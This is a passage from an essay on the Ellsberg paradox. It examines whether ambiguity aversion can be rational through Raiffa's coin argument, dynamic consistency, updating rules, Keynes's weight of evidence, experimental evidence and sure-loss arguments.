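| Bet if heads | Bet if tails | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Black or yellow | Heads wins | Tails wins | Tails wins |
| Black | Red or yellow | Tails wins | Heads wins | Tails wins |

Ellsberg's typical respondent prefers the bet in the first row whichever way the coin lands. Yet both plans give her a chance of winning of exactly 1/2, whatever the colour of the ball. She must either prefer one plan despite the equal chances, or be indifferent between them although she is sure to prefer the first once the coin has landed. I think this version of the argument is more uncomfortable because it does not ask her to compare a known urn with an unknown one.

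We can also read the coin as practical advice, since someone who can choose her colour by tossing a coin has no obvious reason to pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg's respondents were instead comparing bets on a fixed colour. He anticipated the point in a footnote, noting that his questions never let people choose both a colour and an urn, and that a coin might change their answers.

The advice also stops working once the coin has landed. Suppose an agent values the coin plan at $45, the same as a bet on the known urn, and values a bet on either colour from the unknown urn at $30. She buys the plan for $44. After the toss she will accept $31 for the bet she holds, whichever colour it is on, so she loses $13 for certain. To avoid the loss, she must either foresee that she will want to sell or refuse to sell because she remembers why she bought.

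### When the choices look Bayesian

If an agent can commit to randomising, an observer may be unable to tell that she has no single probability measure. Christoph Kuzmics showed this in 2017 using a theorem Abraham Wald had proved for statistical decisions. The result applies to a single decision problem with finitely many states and options, in which the agent never chooses a plan if another has a higher expected utility in every state. Under some probability measure, the plan she chooses then has the highest expected utility of those available, so in that problem she behaves like an expected-utility maximiser.

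Ellsberg's questions show how this can happen. Suppose an experimenter asks someone which urn she prefers for a bet on red and which for a bet on black, then tosses a coin to decide which of her answers to play. If she picks the known urn both times, her chance of winning is 1/2. If she gives red a probability of 1/2 in both urns, every pair of answers is equally good to her, so this pair is among the best.

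To detect a strict preference, the experimenter could add $1 to every bet on the unknown urn. But picking the unknown urn both times then gives the same 1/2 chance as Raiffa's coin plan, plus the extra dollar. An ambiguity-averse agent who sees the experiment as a single problem, with the payment toss coming last, will take the dollar and look Bayesian again, so she reveals her aversion only if she treats each question separately.

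The probability measure that fits her choices may also change from one problem to the next. If she is asked only about red and turns down the unknown urn despite its extra dollar, her choice fits a probability of red somewhat below 1/2. If she does the same when asked only about black on another occasion, that choice fits a probability of black somewhat below 1/2. No single measure fits both choices, although each looks Bayesian on its own.

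### Learning that the ball is not yellow

In the other main argument, the agent learns something between making her plan and making her final choice. The maxmin agent knows that the chance of drawing red from the three-colour urn is 1/3, and thinks the chance of black is between 1/6 and 1/2. Assuming for simplicity that each extra dollar is worth the same to her, she values a bet that pays $100 on "black or yellow" at $67 and one that pays $100 on "red or yellow" at $50.

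Someone draws a ball and will tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she gets $100. If not, she must bet on red or on black. Before she finds out, she prefers planning to bet on black, because this amounts to a bet on "black or yellow".

Now she learns that the ball is not yellow. If she updates every measure in her set by Bayes' rule, a measure that assigned black a probability of b now assigns red a probability of (1/3)/(1/3 + b).

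| | Black was 1/6 | Black was 1/3 | Black was 1/2 | Lowest chance now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, given not yellow | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Black, given not yellow | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

A bet on red is now worth $40 and a bet on black $33, so she wants to abandon her plan and bet on red.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, show that the problem does not depend on this way of updating. In a second game that pays nothing on yellow but is otherwise the same, the typical respondent plans to bet on red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she faces the same choice in both games, so if she chooses the same color in both, she departs from one of her plans.

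The argument has three premises:

- She values a plan only by what it pays for each colour of ball.
- After the news, her choice depends only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this consequentialism.
- She carries out the plan she considered best at the start. This is dynamic consistency.

Consequentialism and dynamic consistency together rule out Ellsberg's typical choices. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi (2009) accepts this conflict, which was already well known, and describes it as a choice of two out of three: consequentialism, dynamic consistency and full freedom in attitudes to ambiguity. The first two are equivalent to the sure-thing principle combined with Savage's way of updating preferences, so nobody who violates the principle can keep both without restriction. The dispute is over whether it is irrational to give up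 one of them.

### Foresight and the price of ignorance

An agent who gives up dynamic consistency and does not foresee her change of mind can harm herself. Suppose she can have a bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 to play the game with the news. She pays, because she plans to bet on black and values that plan at $66 after the fee. When she hears that the ball is not yellow, she switches to red. She ends up with the same "red or yellow" bet she could have had for free, and is $1 worse off whatever the colour of the ball. Siniscalchi agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that this behaviour is not rational.

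If she foresees the switch, she can avoid this loss. But suppose she can choose between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" now, or wait until she hears whether the ball is yellow. Choosing now gets her a bet worth $67, but if she waits, she knows she will bet on red, which leaves her with a bet worth $50. She would therefore pay almost $17 not to hear the news.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this should embarrass her, as it would embarrass a statistician to refuse to look at all the available data. They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, by which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing an analysis of it that gives her no new information. They find it especially strange that someone who dislikes ambiguity, which comes from a lack of reliable information, would pay to have less information.

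Siniscalchi replies that the decision maker pays to choose now because it lets her commit herself to "black or yellow", not because she objects to information. Waiting would give her the news but not that commitment. If she could commit herself to a plan and still hear the news, the news could not hurt her, since one of her possible plans would be to ignore it.

He supports this with a variation in which the news is useful. Without the news, she can choose only "red or yellow" or black alone. If she waits for the news, she can bet on or against yellow when the ball is yellow, and on red or black when it is not. If she could commit to her later choices, she could use the news to put together "black or yellow", worth $67, instead of "red or yellow", worth $50, so the news would be worth $17 to her. If she cannot commit, she knows that she will choose red when the ball is not yellow, so she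 ends up with "red or yellow" whether or not she waits. Being unable to commit therefore costs her exactly the $17 that the news would have added.

This answers the charge that she dislikes information as such, but she is still paying to restrict her own later choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably flush away his cigarettes, because he can't reason his craving away, and that a player in a game may reasonably commit herself to influence an opponent. They say neither reason applies to an agent facing the urn, because she constructed her own way of dealing with uncertainty and is free to change it.

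Siniscalchi doubts that we can separate legitimate urges from illegitimate ones in this way. He also applies their test more strictly than they do. He argues that we should let the agent reconsider her preferences, and that if she still has them, we can't criticise her for being dynamically inconsistent without imposing our own standards on her. I think this is right, but it leaves open whether many people would keep their preferences after seeing that they might pay $17 to stay ignorant. Experiments could answer that, and Siniscalchi himself says that evidence on what people do in such situations may be more useful than abstract debate.

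### Keeping to the plan

The agent could also carry out her plan without binding herself in advance, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. She would then give up consequentialism, since she bets on black after the news only because yellow would have paid $100. If yellow had paid nothing, she would have bet on red.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare this to the mistake of honouring sunk costs. Suppose yellow pays $100 if she first pays a fee, and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't pay the fee, her best plan is to bet on red, which is worth $33. If she does, her best plan is to bet on black if the ball is not yellow, which is worth $67 minus the fee. She therefore pays a fee of $30 but not one of $35. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, she bets on black if the fee was $30 and on red if it was $35, even though she has the same information and the same two bets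 either way, and can't get back a fee she has paid.

Siniscalchi finds this comparison more rhetorical than helpful. The fee determines which plan the decision maker adopts, but it has no direct effect on her choice after the news. We could set it to zero and get the same pattern by comparing a game that pays on yellow with one that does not. She is taking into account the prize on yellow, which made black a good hedge when she formed her plan. The two sides disagree about whether a hedge she no longer needs should still affect her choice.

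Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff developed updating rules that make an agent want to keep to her plan by letting her discard some of her measures when the news arrives. In our example, she needs to discard only those that gave black a chance below 2/9. Under the remaining measures, the chance of black given that the ball is not yellow is between 0.4 and 0.6, and so is the chance of red. The two bets are now equally good, so she has no reason to abandon her plan. In the game that pays nothing on yellow, she discards no measures, and her range for black after the same news is 0.33 to 0.6.

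Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that she is adjusting her beliefs to suit her plan, when only facts should change them. Siniscalchi replies that such adjustments are the point of the approach, but he has his own doubts. In his example, adapted here to Ellsberg's colours, the urn contains 30 red balls and at most 30 black ones, and the rest are yellow. If yellow pays a prize, betting on black is one of the agent's best plans. To keep to it, she must discard every measure except the one that makes the three colours equally likely, so after the news she no longer perceives any ambiguity. If yellow pays nothing, she keeps all her measures and still perceives ambiguity. This is hard to reconcile with Ellsberg's view that ambiguity depends on the quality of one's information, because her information is the same in both games.

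The Allais agent does not have this problem. Siniscalchi points out that a probabilistically sophisticated agent can let past payoffs influence her choices without changing how likely she judges events to be. Keeping to a plan therefore seems to have a bigger downside when the sure-thing principle fails because of ambiguity than when it fails because of a distorted response to known chances.

### Allowing only some kinds of news

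Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider keep consequentialism and require dynamic consistency only for a specified sequence of news. They call a set of measures rectangular if it contains every measure formed by combining the probabilities of the possible news from one measure in the set with the probabilities given that news from another. A maxmin agent with such a set can update every measure by Bayes' rule without changing her plans.

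Our agent's set of measures is rectangular if she learns whether the ball is red, but not if she learns whether it is yellow. One of her measures gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/2, and another gives red a probability of 0.4 once yellow is ruled out. Multiplying the two gives red a probability of 0.2, although she knows that it is 1/3.

She could add all such combinations to her set, but this would change her original choices. The highest chance of red would be 5/6 × 2/3, or about 0.56, so "black or yellow" would be worth only $44. The highest chance of black would be 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, so "red or yellow" would still be worth $50. She would now prefer "red or yellow", and Ellsberg's pattern would disappear.

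Siniscalchi says this approach has been the most popular in applications. It suits a researcher who knows what people will learn and in what order. It is weaker as a defence of Ellsberg's choices, because learning that a ball is not yellow isn't unusual, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice can't leave out a piece of news just because it causes trouble.

### What the evidence can justify

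So far, the agent has been defending herself against charges of incoherence. Her defenders can also ask what would justify the single probability measure her critics want her to have.

John Maynard Keynes raised this issue in his *Treatise on Probability* (1921). He distinguished the balance of the evidence (how far it favours one conclusion over another) from its weight (how much relevant evidence there is). The evidence favours red and black equally in both urns, but there is much more of it for the known urn. Keynes also thought some probabilities cannot be compared. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, it may be arbitrary whether to take an umbrella.

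Zappia (2015) explains in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* that Ellsberg did not mention Keynes in his 1961 paper but discussed him prominently in his doctoral thesis the following year. Ellsberg thought that Keynes's concept of weight was closely related to his own concept of ambiguity. He compared Keynes's umbrella example to a panel of intelligence experts who each give the president a precise but different probability distribution for the Soviet arsenal. Picking one expert's distribution, or averaging them all, would give the president a single distribution but wouldn't remove the disagreement.

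Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* that without information, any choice of a probability measure is arbitrary. If the measure will affect what someone does, they think it is more rational for her to admit she lacks the information than to pretend she has it. They see rationality as a compromise between the coherence of a person's choices and the reasons she can give for them, much like the compromises people make in moral dilemmas.

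Coherence alone does not make beliefs rational. Someone who is convinced, for no reason, that the unknown urn contains only red balls can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2012) conclude in *Rationality of belief* that the Bayesian approach is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational beliefs. Even Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept part of this. In their *Rejoinder* (2009) to their critics, they acknowledge that Bayesian methods do not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

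A Bayesian can reply that the evidence about the unknown urn does justify a probability of 1/2 for each colour, because we have no more reason to expect red than black. This symmetry is enough for a single draw, but it doesn't determine how likely two draws are to match in colour if we replace the ball in between. If we treat all 101 compositions as equally likely, the probability of a match is 67%. If we assume that a fair coin decided the colour of every ball, it is about 50.5%. Both assumptions treat red and black alike, and we have no evidence for choosing between them.

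The evidential defence seems weakest for bets on Ellsberg's urns. Gilboa and colleagues also say that Savage's axioms are more compelling when the states are naturally given than when a theorist has to construct them, and the colours of a ball are clearly naturally given. Their case is stronger for something like a war or a new technology, where symmetry doesn't help in assigning probabilities and even the list of possible states is a matter of judgment.

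The defence also has a gap between belief and choice, because an agent whose evidence does not justify a single probability for red need not prefer the known urn. Bewley's unanimity rule treats such bets as unranked and allows her to choose either. Justifying a preference for the known urn requires a further principle, such as caution, which the evidence does not supply.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that the caution comes from habitual suspicion of anyone who offers a bet. On this view, the habit is sensible in ordinary life, but it leads people to make the typical choices by mistake in an experiment where nobody can manipulate the urn. Siniscalchi finds it hard to believe that most subjects, across many countries and backgrounds, are making the same mistake, and he notes that some experiments have tried to rule it out. But a widespread habit could cause many people to make the same mistake,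 so the number who make these choices doesn't settle whether they are mistaken. It matters more whether they change their minds when someone explains the supposed error.

### Keeping the choice after hearing the argument

Savage had proposed much the same test for his own axioms. He said that anyone considering adopting them should ask how she would react if she noticed that she was violating them. Zappia recounts that when Savage first saw Allais's problem, in Paris in 1952, he made the typical choices, which violated his axioms. On reflection he changed his mind and said that he had corrected an error.

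Savage reacted differently to Ellsberg's problems. Ellsberg names him among the people who still wanted to violate the sure-thing principle after rethinking their choices in light of the axioms, and adds that he has been reluctant to test Savage again. But Savage did not give up his theory. In 1962 Ellsberg was still hoping to persuade him, and described his thesis as "a 400-page letter to you, designed to change your mind".

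Ellsberg thought such cases showed that the axioms were reasonable but not the only reasonable rules for choice, while Raiffa thought they showed that people needed more training. Ellsberg's informal evidence is too limited to decide between these views.

In a more systematic test in 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave students both Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, then showed them a written argument against the choices they had made. Most of the students who had violated the sure-thing principle did not change their minds. This counts against the idea that violations are slips that people correct once someone points them out, although the students may have kept their answers because they did not follow the argument or did not want to seem inconsistent.

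The students had read an argument for the principle, but they had not seen that their preferences could lead them to pay to avoid information or to let a past fee affect their next bet. Al-Najjar and Weinstein rely on those consequences to change people's minds, so keeping a choice after reading the argument is only part of their proposed test.

### From unknown odds to familiar subjects

Some source preferences don't involve unknown odds. Keynes's weight of evidence can support some preferences for familiar subjects. Someone who knows a lot about Stanford and little about Las Vegas has more evidence about student housing at Stanford, so her reason to prefer betting on it is similar to her reason to prefer the known urn.

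Differences in evidence do not justify a basketball fan who would rather bet on an even game than on a coin toss, because she has better evidence about the coin, however much she knows about the teams. Nor do they explain why most people would rather guess tomorrow's movement of a share than yesterday's, when they know almost nothing about either. A Hong Kong resident who would rather bet on a digit of √13 than on a digit of √14 has no evidence that distinguishes the two.

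We could defend these preferences as matters of taste. Siniscalchi treats attitudes to ambiguity this way, like attitudes to risk, and the same defence would cover the basketball fan. But it would also cover superstition, because it only permits the preference without giving a reason for it. The fan does have a reason if she enjoys being right about basketball or wants credit for a good prediction. But then she is choosing between different outcomes, and we no longer need to defend a preference for the source itself.

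The argument about sure losses also applies differently to the two cases. De Finetti assumed that a person would buy or sell a bet at the same price, and showed that a bookmaker could then guarantee himself a profit unless her prices behaved like probabilities. Ellsberg saw no reason she should be willing to take both sides. He followed the statistician Cedric Smith, who had shown that if she only buys, she is safe from a sure loss as long as her prices for an event and its complement add to no more than the prize. Someone who pays at most $40 for a $100 bet on each colour in the unknown urn meets this condition, even though no probability measure fits her prices.

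The fan can be led into a sure loss. If she will pay up to $55 for a $100 bet on either team, someone can sell her both bets at $54 each, and she will lose $8 whichever team wins. She can avoid this if, once she holds the first bet, she notices that the second would only make her $100 certain and refuses to pay $54 for it. The agent with the urn needs similar care to avoid missing a sure gain. If someone offers her a bet on each of the two colours at $45 each and she considers them one at a time, she will turn both down, although together they cost $90 and are certain to pay $100.
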